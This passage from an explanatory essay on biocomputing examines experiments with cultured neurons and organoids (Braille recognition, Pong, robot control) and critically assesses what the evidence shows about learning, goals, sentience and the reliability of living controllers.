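*Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (2026) describes a handwritten-digit recognition task on the same Cortical Labs hardware, and separates training the classifier from training the cells more clearly. The researchers first stimulate the culture without feedback and train a classifier on its responses. They then use this classifier to guess each digit, and give the culture feedback according to whether the guess was right. The feedback is meant to make the cells' responses easier to tell apart.

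### Reading Braille without feedback

Headlines in October 2026, such as *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs* (McRae, 2026), credited organoids with another skill. The Braille study includes an unusually useful baseline for judging that claim.

In *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*, Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2026) slid a touch sensor on a robot arm across each of the 26 Braille letters ten times at each of five depths, making 1,300 recordings. They divided the sensor's surface into eight regions and matched each to one of the eight electrodes under a human brain organoid. Fixed rules converted the touch signals from each region into pulses. Stronger contact, for example, produced more pulses, between four and ten.

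The team counted the spikes at each electrode for half a second after each stimulus. A support vector machine, the same type of program that detected scent from the silkmoth's walk, then learned to identify the letter from the eight counts. It was right 61 per cent of the time on average with one organoid and 83 per cent with the combined responses of three, compared with about 4 per cent for guessing.

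The team then trained the same type of program directly on the stimulation pattern, without an organoid, and it identified 82 per cent of the letters. The three organoids together therefore preserved the information the encoder had put into the pulses, while a single organoid lost some of it. No organoid could have added information about the letter, since the pulses were its only source.

The organoids received no feedback in this experiment, so nothing steered them towards more useful responses over time. The researchers designed the encoder and trained only the decoder.

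Liu and colleagues think the organoids help by resisting noise. When they corrupted half of the channels, accuracy was 68 to 83 per cent with the three organoids, compared with 55 to 67 per cent with the stimulation pattern. But they added the noise to the spike counts after the organoids had responded, so the organoids could not have filtered it out. Three organoids also give three versions of the same signal, and a program can often recover a damaged part of one from the others. Three copies of the stimulation pattern, each with its own noise, would make a fairer comparison.

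### The robot dog and the 15-unit network

*Un chien robot guidé par des neurones humains vivants* (Adrien, 2026) cautiously describes the cells in Cortical Labs' robot dog as helping to choose its movements. WATTBA's *Gekweekte menselijke zenuwcellen op een chip sturen een robothond naar een doel* (2026) states that the test in which the cells outscored a well-known AI program was virtual. The scores of 1.18 and 1.25 also come from the simulated grid. Zhou and colleagues report no trials with a robot and mention robotic control only as a long-term possibility.

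The dog shows that decoded spikes can select commands for a physical machine. To measure what the cells contribute, someone would have to count successful and failed walks, then repeat the test with a chip that has no cells. Moving from the grid to a laboratory floor could also matter, since a real robot can slip or stop slightly off course.

*Non-genetic neuromodulation with graphene optoelectronic actuators* describes an earlier robot dog whose behaviour depends even less on the living tissue. When a sensor on the robot detects an obstacle about 25 centimetres away, it triggers a preset light stimulus to a brain organoid. The stimulus can signal that there is an obstacle but not which way to go round it. If the robot reliably turns away, that is mostly because of the sensor and how the turn was programmed.

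*Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports on HIVE, a network of 15 CL1 units from Cortical Labs. The company tested it on recognising symbols and steering a virtual character. The linked units divided the tasks between them and completed them more accurately and efficiently, and the network was also more resilient.

A group can get better results without its members having learned more. If each of 15 units answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote will be right about 79 per cent of the time. Skinner's team put three pigeons in one missile for the same reason. To separate this effect from learning, a test would have to compare the network with the pooled answers of 15 units that had never received feedback.

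### What sets the objective

In all these projects the designer defines the score. On the grid, the score is calculated by a formula in a program, and the cells receive only pulses, not the formula or the score. A hungry pigeon wants grain before any training begins, but there is no comparable reason to expect a neuron in a dish to favour five regular bursts over a period of irregular ones.

Kagan's reason, which also guided the company's 2022 Pong experiment, is that neurons should learn to avoid signals they can't predict. Even if that is right, it doesn't guarantee the result a designer wants. The cultures under the worst settings also received unpredictable pulses after their mistakes, but they went on to make more mistakes.

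In practice, selection from outside ties the behaviour to the designer's objective. Zhou and colleagues searched for stimulation settings under which the cells' own changes happened to raise the score. Robbins and colleagues searched for a suitable circuit in each organoid, and their program then kept searching for pulses that improved the balancing. In both cases, people or software with access to the score chose from the changes the cells supplied.

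This makes the objective easy to change but hard to teach to the neurons. To reward the agent for avoiding the odour instead of following it, a programmer would only have to change a sign in the reward formula. Nobody knows whether the twelve good settings would still work after that change, or whether the team would have to search again. Redirecting a silkmoth takes a new receptor or a supply of bombykol, but the designer can then be fairly confident about what the moth will follow.

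The culture might also respond to the pulses as intended and still miss the objective. Under the grid's reward rule, an agent with food on its left has to turn before it can approach, and turning brings random pulses. If the culture did treat those pulses as punishment, they would discourage it from turning.

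## Whether cultured neurons have goals of their own

A moth steering a robot still has its own drive. Nerve tissue cut out of an animal keeps some of the animal's wiring, but it has lost the body and senses through which a drive normally works. Neurons grown from separated cells have lost the wiring too. If either kind of tissue still sought or avoided something, a designer would have to work around that tendency.

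### The lamprey's brainstem and the light

In 2000, a group at Northwestern University connected the brain of a larval lamprey to a small two-wheeled robot, which *Connecting Brains to Robots* (2000) describes as an artificial body for the tissue. *New perspectives on the dialogue between brains and machines*, a review by Mussa-Ivaldi, Alford and colleagues (2010), describes the setup in more detail. The researchers kept the brain alive in a saline solution. Light sensors on the robot's left and right set how often electrodes on the two sides of the brainstem delivered pulses. These electrodes lay among fibres of the vestibular system, which a lamprey uses to sense which way is up. Two more electrodes recorded from neurons that normally command swimming, and the firing rate on each side set the speed of the wheel on that side.

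The robot stood in a circular arena with lamps around the edge. When a lamp came on, the robot usually drove towards the light along a curved path. Perkins reports in *Lamprey cyborg sees the light and responds* that this was the most common response in experiments with more than 40 brains. But the robot could also drive away from the light, or in a circle or spiral, depending on where the electrodes were.

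Simple wiring could explain why most of the brains steered towards light and a few steered away, without assuming that they had goals. Valentino Braitenberg's 1984 book *Vehicles* describes imaginary vehicles with sensors wired directly to their wheels. If each light sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, a lamp on the right speeds up the left wheel, and the vehicle turns towards the lamp. The vehicle turns away if each sensor drives the wheel on its own side.

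A brainstem contains both kinds of connection. In a simplified version, let c be the strength of the crossed connections and u the strength of the uncrossed ones:

left wheel = c · L_right + u · L_left

right wheel = c · L_left + u · L_right

Here L_left and L_right are the amounts of light at the two sensors. The robot turns right when the left wheel is faster, and the difference between the wheels is

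left wheel − right wheel = (c − u) · (L_right − L_left)

The robot turns towards the brighter side if c is 3 and u is 1, and away from it just as sharply if c is 1 and u is 3. Moving an electrode could change which connections dominate, and so turn approach into avoidance without changing any goal the tissue might have.

The researchers speculated that the brain responded to the light signals as if they indicated the lamprey's orientation in the water. If so, the tissue had kept part of a balance reflex, and the robot approached lamps only because the researchers had connected light sensors to the tissue. Crossing the cables to the wheels should therefore make a light-approaching robot avoid light. The moth robot, however, often reached its target even with crossed cables, because the moth also had a search strategy.

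The team could predict the robot's paths fairly well. They stimulated the brain at various frequencies, fitted equations to its responses, and used these to simulate the robot. A cubic equation reproduced the real paths better than a linear one, but a fourth-degree equation did much worse because it also fitted the noise. A linear equation with a simple memory did better than the more complicated polynomials:

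y_t = W · x_t + V · y_t−1

Here x_t and y_t are the stimulation and firing on the two sides at time t, and W and V are tables of weights. The last term makes the response depend on how active the neurons were just before.

In another experiment, the researchers made the left sensor ten times less sensitive, exposed the system to random lights for about 20 minutes, and then restored the sensor. Afterwards, the robot tended to veer right. In the model, the main cause was that the neurons driving the right wheel had become less excitable after receiving less input while the left sensor was weak.

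This result suggests the tissue was not compensating for the weakened sensor. With crossed connections, a weak left sensor slows the right wheel, so the robot would have veered right from the start. Tissue correcting the error should have become more excitable on that side and made the robot veer left afterwards, much as the goldfish erred in the opposite direction once their steering returned to normal. The lamprey's neurons instead became less excitable and made the error worse.

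### Learning to stop the pulses

Cultures like those in the grid experiment have no inherited reflexes, because their connections grow anew in the dish. They can inherit only how individual cells respond and change. The question is whether that is enough to make a whole culture seek or avoid something.

Goded Shahaf and Shimon Marom reported in 2001 that they had trained cultured rat neurons by taking a stimulus away. They stimulated one part of a culture until a chosen group of neurons elsewhere responded within about 50 milliseconds, and then stopped. After several rounds, the chosen neurons responded quickly and reliably.

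Marom proposed that stimulation moves the network through many configurations by repeatedly altering its connections, and that stopping the stimulation leaves it in the one that worked. Sinapayen, Masumori and Ikegami (2017), in *Learning by stimulation avoidance*, object that this doesn't explain why training takes several rounds, or why the next round of stimulation doesn't undo the successful configuration.

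They propose that the timing of spikes does the work. In many animals, a connection from neuron A to neuron B becomes stronger if A fires up to about 20 milliseconds before B, and weaker if A fires up to about 20 milliseconds after B. This is *spike-timing-dependent plasticity*. A common version of the rule is

Δw = +0.1 · e^(−s/20) if A fires first

Δw = −0.1 · e^(−s/20) if B fires first

where Δw is the change in the strength of the connection and s is the gap in milliseconds.

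Suppose a pulse makes input neuron A fire, and output neuron B fires 5 milliseconds later. The connection from A to B gains about 0.08. If the pulses continue and A fires again 5 milliseconds after B, the connection loses the same amount. But if B's firing switches off the pulses, A does not fire again and the connection keeps its gain, so B is slightly more likely to fire the next time A does.

The same rule weakens the connection from A to B if B's firing switches the pulses on, because A then fires just after B. Activity that ends stimulation therefore becomes more common, and activity that starts it becomes rarer. No cell needs information about the task, and nothing in the network has to represent stimulation as bad.

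Sinapayen and colleagues tested this in simulated networks of 100 neurons. The task was to make one group of neurons fire while another stayed quiet. With stimulation, 18 of 20 networks learned it, while none did without stimulation. However, the second group ended up firing just as often as the first, but at different moments. The networks had met the condition for stopping the stimulation without learning to keep the second group quiet. When the researchers reduced network-wide bursts of activity and added a rule that firing in the second group would trigger stimulation, that group became less active.

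The living cultures are harder to explain this way. The simulation delivered 1,000 pulses a second. In *The Effect of Slow Electrical Stimuli to Achieve Learning in Cultured Networks*, le Feber, Stegenga and Rutten (2010) repeated the rat experiment with one pulse every three to five seconds. At that pace, a successful response prevents a pulse that would have arrived seconds later, far outside the 20-millisecond window. A pulse can set off a burst that outlasts it, but spike timing alone doesn't explain why cancelling the next pulse would matter.

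Le Feber and colleagues also found that the learning was less reliable than it had appeared in the original study. In five of ten experiments, the cultures needed fewer pulses at first, needed more around the twentieth round, and then settled at a low level. Three reached a low level immediately, and two fluctuated without a clear trend. The original study had reported only the first 10 to 12 rounds, before most of the setbacks would have appeared.

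They also measured how much the connections changed, by multiplying the fraction that changed significantly by the average size of the change. This index was 0.43 after about five hours of training, 0.20 after a similar period of random stimulation, and 0.10 with no stimulation. Letting the culture's responses control the pulses therefore seems to have increased the amount of change, but the index does not show whether the changes were in a useful direction. A better control would replay the exact pulses that a trained culture received to another culture, whose responses would not affect them.

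### Learning to make the input predictable

A second account comes from the *free energy principle*, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. It holds that any self-organising system separate from its surroundings behaves as if it were minimising a quantity called variational free energy. For a system that receives an input o and has an internal model of the hidden causes s behind it, free energy is

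F = D[q(s), p(s | o)] − ln p(o)

The first term measures how far the system's current estimate of the causes, q(s), is from the best estimate given the input, and it is never negative. The second term, −ln p(o), is the *surprise* of the input, which is large when the input has a low probability under the model. F is therefore never less than the surprise, so reducing F lowers the upper limit on surprise.

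For example, if pulses always arrive at all eight electrodes together, their location is certain and has zero surprise. If each pulse arrives at one of the eight electrodes at random, even a perfect model gives the correct electrode a probability of only 1/8, which is a surprise of 3 bits (using base-2 logarithms).

A system can reduce surprise by improving its model or by acting so that its input fits the model better. Improving the model does not help with truly random pulses, so the system can only act to prevent them. If a designer delivers random pulses after every mistake, the system should therefore make fewer mistakes.

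On this account, the cells have something like a general aim, to keep their input predictable. The aim is not specific to Pong, but it would lead them to play well if playing badly made their input unpredictable.

### The Pong experiment

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) tested this prediction with neurons from the cortex of mouse embryos and human neurons grown from stem cells. Most chips were plated with roughly 800,000 to a million cells. Which of eight electrodes delivered the pulses indicated where the ball was relative to the paddle, and the pulse frequency rose from 4 to 40 per second as the ball came closer. Activity in one part of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in another moved it down.

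When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes delivered regular pulses together, at 100 per second for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of pulses at random places and times, at twice the voltage used to signal the ball's position, followed by a four-second pause. The ball then restarted in a random direction.

The main comparison covered 399 sessions, including 101 with nine mouse cultures and 138 with eleven human ones. The three controls were chips with fluid but no cells, living cultures that moved the paddle but received no stimulation, and a simulation in which random noise moved the paddle. The researchers compared the average number of hits before a miss in the first five minutes of each session with the average in the next fifteen.

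Only the living cultures playing with stimulation improved. The t statistics were 6.15 for the mouse cultures and 10.44 for the human ones. Dividing each by the square root of the number of sessions gives standardised effects (the average improvement divided by the standard deviation of the improvements) of about 0.6 and 0.9. These are fairly large, but they measure how consistent the improvement was rather than how skilled the cultures became, and a small but steady gain in hits could produce them.

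The result for human neurons has a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, which matches a test that treats all 138 sessions as independent. But the sessions came from only eleven cultures, and those with the same culture probably resemble each other, so the evidence is weaker than it would be if they were independent. Part of the human cultures' improvement also came from a poor start, as they did worse than the chips without cells in the first five minutes.

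Other results help rule out simple explanations. Kidney cells, which are not electrically active, did not improve. The noise-driven paddle moved more than any other but did no better than the other controls, so extra movement alone did not improve play. In an early pilot, the team suspected that the equipment was recording its own pulses as neural activity, which would make even an empty chip seem to play. They later made the program ignore activity in the paddle-moving regions whenever it sent a pulse.

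A second experiment, with 486 sessions, compared three kinds of feedback:

- In the *stimulus* condition, hits and misses brought the same pulses as before.
- In the *silent* condition, a miss brought a period without any stimulation, and a hit brought no special pulses.
- In the *no-feedback* condition, the ball simply bounced off the wall behind the paddle and play continued.

Only the cultures in the stimulus condition improved significantly during a session (t = 7.48, or a standardised effect of about 0.5 at nine sessions per culture). Later in the sessions, the silent condition also produced longer rallies than the no-feedback condition, but by a smaller margin.

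This is good evidence that feedback matters, but it does not show that the feedback's predictability matters. The pulses after a miss differed from those after a hit in voltage, frequency, duration and number of active electrodes, as well as in randomness. The silent condition removed the pulses after both hits and misses. The no-feedback condition changed the game, since the ball never restarted and its whole path was predictable from the start.

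The researchers also measured the *information entropy* of the cultures' activity as a stand-in for average surprise. As the theory predicts, entropy was lower during play than at rest and rose after random pulses. But relative to the number of spikes, it rose even higher after silence, and the cultures in the silent condition did not improve significantly. A rise in this measure is therefore not enough to produce learning. Kagan and colleagues call these findings supportive but "not conclusive", and note that the theory concerns the surprise expected from an action as well as current surprise.

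Improvements within a session also did not carry over reliably to later days. This does not rule out a lasting aim, because a culture could keep an aim and forget how to achieve it. However, a designer would have to retrain the culture each time.

### Pulses without a fixed meaning

Kagan and colleagues also mention that the feedback could work as in the design of the grid experiment, with regular pulses preserving the connections in use and irregular ones breaking them up. The cells would then not need to predict anything, and randomness would matter only through its physical effect on connections.

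This explanation would be more convincing if the same kinds of pulses had the same effects in other experiments. *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior* reverses the roles, using patterned pulses to change a network and random background pulses to stabilise what it has learned. Mussa-Ivaldi and colleagues describe a robot steered by cultured neurons, which received rapid trains of pulses as a "punishment" when the robot hit obstacles. The robot then hit fewer of them, whereas in Pong a rapid train followed success. The strength, length and location of the pulses differed, so these results may not conflict, but they give little reason to think that neurons generally prefer regular pulses to random ones.

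Recent work makes a fixed preference look less likely. Robbins and colleagues found that pulses to the same pair of neurons in their pole-balancing organoids could help or harm, depending on the state of the tissue. In the 2026 grid experiment, Zhou and colleagues call the ordered pulses "reinforcing" and the random ones "plasticity inducing", and neither term implies that the cells avoid surprise. Cultures under the worst settings became less accurate even though mistakes still brought random pulses. A failure to detect the odour signal properly, which a defender of the free energy account could argue was the cause, would explain a lack of improvement better than a decline.

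*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, the 2025 comparison with learning programs, used the same Pong system and similar cells. It provides evidence about how quickly cultures learn, but not about which explanation of their learning is correct. Fred Jordan, a co-founder of the Swiss company FinalSpark, which rents access to brain organoids, said in *Biocomputing* (Spichak, 2026) that training is the field's biggest challenge. Engineers know how to adjust the connections in an artificial network to improve its output, but they have no equally reliable method for living tissue.

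### Removing, reversing and fixing the feedback

Changing the feedback in Pong would help to separate the two main accounts.

| Change to the feedback | Prediction if cultures learn to end stimulation | Prediction if cultures learn to make input predictable | Result in Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed, and play continues after a miss | no improvement | no improvement | no improvement |
| Silence after a miss | more misses | some improvement, because the ball restarts at random | no significant improvement, but longer rallies than with no feedback |
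| Reversed, with random pulses after hits and regular ones after misses | depends on the timing of the pulses | more misses | not tested |
| Constant, with the same pulses after hits and misses | no improvement | at most a little, because of the random restart | not tested |

Removing the feedback cannot distinguish between the two accounts, because both predict the result that Kagan and colleagues found. Replacing the feedback with silence is more informative. A miss then switched off all stimulation for a while, so if cultures learn to end stimulation, they should have missed more often. They instead did better than cultures without feedback, which counts somewhat against the account that they learn to end stimulation. But the free energy account predicted an improvement that was not clearly there either.

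The stimulation-avoidance account gives no clear prediction for the standard game, because a miss did not obviously bring more stimulation than continued play. The random pulses after a miss were stronger than those during play, but they came at 5 per second, near the bottom of the range used during play, and were followed by a four-second pause. Predicting the outcome from Sinapayen and colleagues' rule would require knowing the exact order of pulses and spikes.

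Reversing the feedback would be a strong test of whether the feedback directs the change in the cultures' play. If the cultures then learned to miss, their improvement in the normal game could hardly come from stimulation in general. But both the free energy account and the simpler idea that regular pulses stabilise connections predict more misses under reversed feedback, so the test would not show why the feedback works.

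Researchers could isolate the effect of predictability by giving two groups of cultures the same number of pulses after a miss, with the same voltage and the same use of each electrode. One group would receive the same sequence every time, and the other a new random sequence each time. If only the second group improved, unpredictability would be the likely reason. Kagan and colleagues suggest two other tests, delaying the effect of the neurons' activity on the game and delivering stimulation unrelated to the game.

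Until someone runs such tests, designers have little reason to assume that randomness always works as a punishment. There is much stronger evidence that feedback can change a culture's behaviour than that the culture has a goal.

### The dispute over sentience

Kagan and colleagues concluded that their cultures displayed "intelligent and sentient behavior". Thirty researchers disputed this in a letter, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). They argued that scientists' negative reaction was legitimate and questioned whether the experiment supported its main claim. Longer rallies can show that a culture adapts, but calling the change intelligent suggests more than adaptation.

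The Pong team defended their technical use of the words in a reply, *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023). Their original study had defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, and they described this definition as an attempt to make the term more modest and testable. They also noted that researchers have proposed at least 71 definitions of intelligence. They denied overselling their work but acknowledged leaving out earlier studies cited by Balci and colleagues, and they proposed that future papers include glossaries.

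The reply clarifies what the team meant but adds no evidence about learning. Their definition also leaves open whether the culture can feel anything, which is what many readers would take the word to mean. In comments published by the Science Media Centre (2022), the neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones called the results interesting and important but described them as "simple" circuit responses.

If a culture could suffer, a designer would need a moral justification for delivering four seconds of unpleasant pulses after every mistake, and some tasks might be unacceptable however well the culture performed them. Thomas Hartung, who works on biocomputing at Johns Hopkins University, told Spichak that current experiments are still far from raising such concerns. An ethicist nevertheless attends all his laboratory's meetings so that the team can discuss problems with privacy or consciousness before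 they arise.

Avoidance alone doesn't show that a stimulus feels bad. Sinapayen and colleagues' simulated networks, including one with only three neurons, also changed in ways that reduced their stimulation, and few people would conclude that those three neurons had suffered. Brain-like electrical activity isn't sufficient evidence either. *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?* notes that some organoids produce signals resembling an electroencephalogram, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, but similar signals can come from tissue that lacks many of a whole brain's functions.

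## How much living controllers vary and drift

A designer who uses a dish of neurons, a moth or a cockroach to control a machine needs it to respond tomorrow roughly as it did today. All of these controllers vary, but that makes the machine hard to predict only when nobody knows what the variation depends on.

Suppose a male silkmoth responded to a puff of bombykol 90 per cent of the time by day and 10 per cent at night. Someone who tested moths at random hours without a clock would see a response half the time and could do no better than guess. Someone with a clock would be right nine times out of ten. Statisticians split the variance of an outcome Y into a part that a known condition S explains and a part that remains:

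Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | S]) + E[Var(Y | S)]

If Y is 1 when the moth responds and 0 when it does not, the total variance here is 0.25, which measures how variable the moth is. The time of day explains 0.16 of this. The remaining 0.09 measures how unpredictable the moth is to an observer who knows the time, so it depends on what the observer knows as well as on the moth.

### A moth's age, the time of day and the last whiff

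Real silkmoths do respond differently at different times of day, though not necessarily by this much. The researchers who work with the moth robot test the moths during the light part of the day, because silkmoths are active by day and their sensitivity to bombykol follows their internal clock. They use adults 2 to 8 days old and keep the temperature above 20 degrees during tests. Before the experiment, they store the moths at 15 degrees, which makes them less active.

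Serotonin, a signalling chemical in the brain, probably contributes to the daily change in the male moth's sensitivity to bombykol. According to *Molecular and neural mechanisms of sex pheromone reception and processing*, its level in the male's brain follows a similar daily pattern, and injecting it made males more sensitive. Males kept away from females and their scent sometimes flutter their wings during the day. Wing fluttering is normally part of the response to bombykol, so the moth's internal state can produce some of that behaviour without the pheromone.

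Age, time and temperature are easy to measure, so a designer can plan around them. Keeping moths under a shifted light cycle could probably make their active period fall at night. Earlier exposure to bombykol is harder to manage, because it makes a moth less sensitive and the moth has to smell bombykol to control the machine. The researchers use as little scent as possible when they check that a newly mounted moth walks normally, but a long search would expose it to far more. The evidence for this effect is unpublished, so it is hard to say how quickly a working moth would become unreliable.

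The moth robot's perfect scores therefore come from young moths that had smelled little bombykol, in a warm tunnel during their active hours.

### Differences between individuals

Two moths of the same age, tested at the same hour, can still behave differently. The best evidence on such differences comes from vinegar flies. In one set of experiments, a fly walked back and forth between two black stripes, which a water-filled trench kept it from reaching. Some flies took a narrow, straight path and others wandered widely. Each fly largely kept its style, and path widths on different days had correlations of 0.74 to 0.77.

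Genes did not explain these differences. Flies from lines inbred for 20 generations varied as much as ordinary flies. When the researchers bred the straightest and the widest walkers separately, the two groups of offspring walked alike. Much of the variation came from chance events during development, which connect a group of visual neurons unequally on the left and right sides of the brain. Flies with more unequal wiring walked narrower paths. The correlation was −0.67, so the asymmetry accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation. When the researchers silenced these neurons, the relationship disappeared.

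A genetically uniform stock of insects won't necessarily provide uniform controllers. Individual flies differ in their preferences for odours, light and temperature, according to *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila*, and designers use odours and light to steer insects.

Mathejczyk, Knief and colleagues (2026), in *Individuality across environmental context in Drosophila melanogaster*, found a serious limit to one possible remedy, which is to test each animal and keep the best. They tested about 400 flies at 23 and 32 degrees, in light and darkness, and in a round arena and a Y-shaped one. The table gives the correlation between flies' behaviour before and after each kind of change.

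| Behaviour | Temperature changed | Lighting changed | Arena changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| Keeping away from the centre | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Speed of turning | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.09 |

Warmth made the flies more active on average, but the fastest flies tended to remain the fastest. Changing the arena had little effect on the averages but changed how individual flies ranked. The correlation between a fly's speeds in the two arenas was 0.09, so speed in one explains less than 1 per cent of the variation in the other.

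A Y-shaped maze restricts how a fly can walk, which might account for some of this. But Mathejczyk and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested flies in two arenas that showed the same pair of stripes, one lit by fluorescent tubes and the other by LEDs. A fly's attention to the stripes in the first arena did not predict its attention in the second, although the group averages were similar. Only measures of general activity in one arena predicted those in the other.

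If silkmoths resemble flies in this respect, a builder who picks the best moth in a wind tunnel may find that it is only average in a warehouse. The group's average success rate could still carry over to the warehouse, even if the ranking of individuals did not.

### Escapes that evolved to vary

An animal can also respond differently each time to the same stimulus. This variation, which engineers tend to treat as noise, may help the animal escape predators. A predator can head off its prey if it can anticipate where the prey will run, so selection may favour prey that vary their direction. *Unpredictability of escape trajectory explains predator evasion ability and microhabitat preference* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2017) links unpredictable escape paths in desert rodents to their ability to evade predators.

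In *Cockroaches Keep Predators Guessing by Using Preferred Escape Trajectories* (2008), Domenici, Booth and colleagues startled five American cockroaches with puffs of air, 75 to 93 times each. They measured the angle between the puff and the direction in which the insect ran, where 180 degrees is directly away. The 431 escapes clustered near 90, 120, 150 and 180 degrees, rather than being uniform or spread around a single best direction.

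A random guess at which 30-degree sector a cockroach will escape into would be right one time in twelve. Knowing the four angles raises the chance to about one in four, or somewhat better because the cockroaches did not use all four equally. A single escape is therefore unpredictable even though the distribution of escapes is quite predictable.

The five cockroaches had similar distributions, so studying a particular one would not help much in predicting its behaviour. Domenici and colleagues also startled 86 other cockroaches once each, and the peaks were within about four degrees of the earlier ones. Most of the variation is within each animal, whereas in the flies much of it was between animals.

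The exact angles may differ in other laboratories. When Domenici and colleagues reanalysed two older data sets, they again found several evenly spaced peaks, but at different angles. One set had five, at 50, 88, 126, 164 and 201 degrees. The insects came from other colonies, and the earlier experimenters had aimed more of the puffs at the head.

Some of this variation may also be predictable. Kawabata, Akada and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple preferred escape trajectories are explained by a geometric model*, studied red sea bream fleeing from a dummy predator. In their model, a fish can escape by moving sideways out of the predator's path or by staying ahead of the predator until the attack ends. Turning takes time, so the best direction depends on which way the fish is facing at the start. The model reproduced the two main peaks in the fish's escape directions, near 120 to 130 and 170 to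 180 degrees. Knowing a fish's starting position therefore allows a better forecast than knowing only the overall distribution.

It is also uncertain whether being unpredictable saves prey. In *Responsive robotic prey reveal how predators adapt to predictability in escape tactics* (Szopa-Comley and Ioannou, 2022), cichlid fish each chased magnet-driven prey in 20 trials. The prey always fled at the same angle for some fish and at random angles for others. The fish caught both kinds equally quickly. Those facing random prey approached at a moderate speed and accelerated harder during the chase, so unpredictability may have made them use more energy without saving the prey. The result covers one predator species and prey that fled in a straight line, but it weakens the general argument that selection must favour random escapes.

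Some cyborg insects are steered by electrical pulses to the cerci, whose hairs detect puffs of air. If the pulses set off part of the insect's escape response, some of the variation in its turns may come from the response itself, and better electrodes would not remove it. Researchers could check by plotting the distribution of turns from many identical pulses and looking for separate peaks.

### Cultures that change within hours

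Talavera and Ulmann put the lifespan of a brain organoid at about 100 days to 15 months or more, depending on how researchers maintain it. Organoids have no blood supply, so the tissue eventually begins to die. A culture's responses can become unusable much sooner.

In *Computing with Living Neurons*, Kim, Dou and colleagues (2026) measured how much cultures differ and how fast they change. They grew mouse motor neurons that respond to blue light and recorded the spontaneous activity of more than 500 samples. The samples fell into four types, although the team had prepared them all the same way.

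| Type | Share of samples | Spontaneous activity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7% | uncoordinated spikes |
| B | 32% | bursts across the network about every 10 seconds, with single spikes in between |
| C | 44% | similar bursts about every second |
| D | 17% | short, regular bursts with few spikes in between |

The team then showed cultures ten one-second patterns of light flashes. For an hour, a program learned to identify the pattern from the cells' firing, using 3,600 examples. The team then tested it for 12 hours without retraining it. Type C cultures did best, with about 80 per cent correct early on, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Accuracy peaked within one to two hours of training and then fell markedly. By about four hours, the responses to different patterns overlapped so much that the program could no longer separate them well. Kim and colleagues do not know why this happens.

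The differences between cultures were easier to predict than the decline. Recordings of at least five minutes of spontaneous activity before training indicated which cultures would do well. Type B cultures probably did poorly because their bursts were too slow for one-second patterns, so they might do better on a slower task.

Kim and colleagues also slowed the decline by giving the cultures weak, regular pulses of light to steady their activity. They report improvements of about 300 per cent in both accuracy and how long a trained program stayed useful. A culture that starts at 80 per cent can't improve that much, so the accuracy figure presumably reflects weaker cultures or later hours. Adapting a program trained on one culture to another with similar activity cut the second culture's training time by 80 per cent, to a few minutes.

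Cultures also change from day to day. In *From Neural Activity to Computation* (2025), researchers trained a classifier on a culture's responses from one day and tested it on the next two sessions, held on different days. They warn that responses to identical stimulation may vary substantially between days. They also trained and tested a separate classifier within each day and averaged the accuracies. That average can be high even if a classifier trained on one day fails on the next, so the test across days is the relevant one for a machine that has to work all week.

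Published results can also leave out the most unusual cultures. In *Neuro-Inspired Visual Pattern Recognition via Biological Reservoir Computing*, a larger study from the same group, Ciampi, Iannello and colleagues (2026) monitored their cultures as they matured and excluded anomalous ones before the experiments. Excluding them is sensible laboratory practice, but a manufacturer would have to count the rejected cultures too.

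Healthy brains change in a similar way without obvious harm. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) defines *representational drift* as a gradual change in how individual neurons encode a constant input, with no noticeable change in behaviour. In the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, drift sped up when researchers regularly returned animals to the same environment. Neurons that receive the pattern of activity across many cells can still decode it even as individual cells change.

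A fixed decoder may not handle the change as well, because in y = d(b(e(x))) the living part b has changed and the decoder d has not. Retraining d can help, but it requires new examples with known answers. Researchers have these in a laboratory, where they know which light pattern they have just shown, but nobody can supply the correct moves for a robot searching a building.

### What an average over cultures hides

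Zhou and colleagues averaged scores over several cultures in their grid study, so that a setting would not look good only because it suited one of them. How much averaging helps depends on whether the cultures' scores go up and down together. If each score has variance σ² and any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average over n cultures is

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

Averaging the outputs of four uncorrelated cultures reduces the variance to a quarter of a single culture's. If the correlation between cultures is 0.2, the variance falls only to 0.4 of a single culture's, and adding more cultures cannot bring it below 0.2. Cultures could be correlated if they come from the same batch of cells or receive the same nutrient fluid.

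Averaging can't remove a fault that affects every culture. In the first stage of their study, Zhou and colleagues stimulated one side of each chip and read the actions from the other. Neurons covered the chips unevenly, which limited this design, so the team moved the stimulation to the middle.

An average is also a poor guide to how the worst culture performs. Suppose one setting scores 60 on each of four cultures, and another scores 90, 90, 50 and 10. Both average 60, but a machine normally runs on a single culture, so a builder who uses the second setting and picks a culture at random has a one-in-four chance of getting a machine that hardly works. Reporting the lowest score beside the average would show this risk. Combining several cultures in one machine would give some protection against a bad one, as with Skinner's three pigeons.

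### Twelve successes in twelve runs

With its normal steering and a clear view, the moth robot succeeded in 12 runs out of 12 at each spacing of its air tubes. If the true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of 12 successes in a row is p¹². The lower end of a two-sided 95 per cent confidence interval is the value of p that makes this probability 2.5 per cent:

p = 0.025^(1/12) ≈ 0.74

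A perfect record over 12 runs is therefore compatible with a robot that fails about one time in four. The researchers would need 368 consecutive successes to raise the lower limit on the success rate to 99 per cent, and almost 3,700 to raise it to 99.9 per cent.

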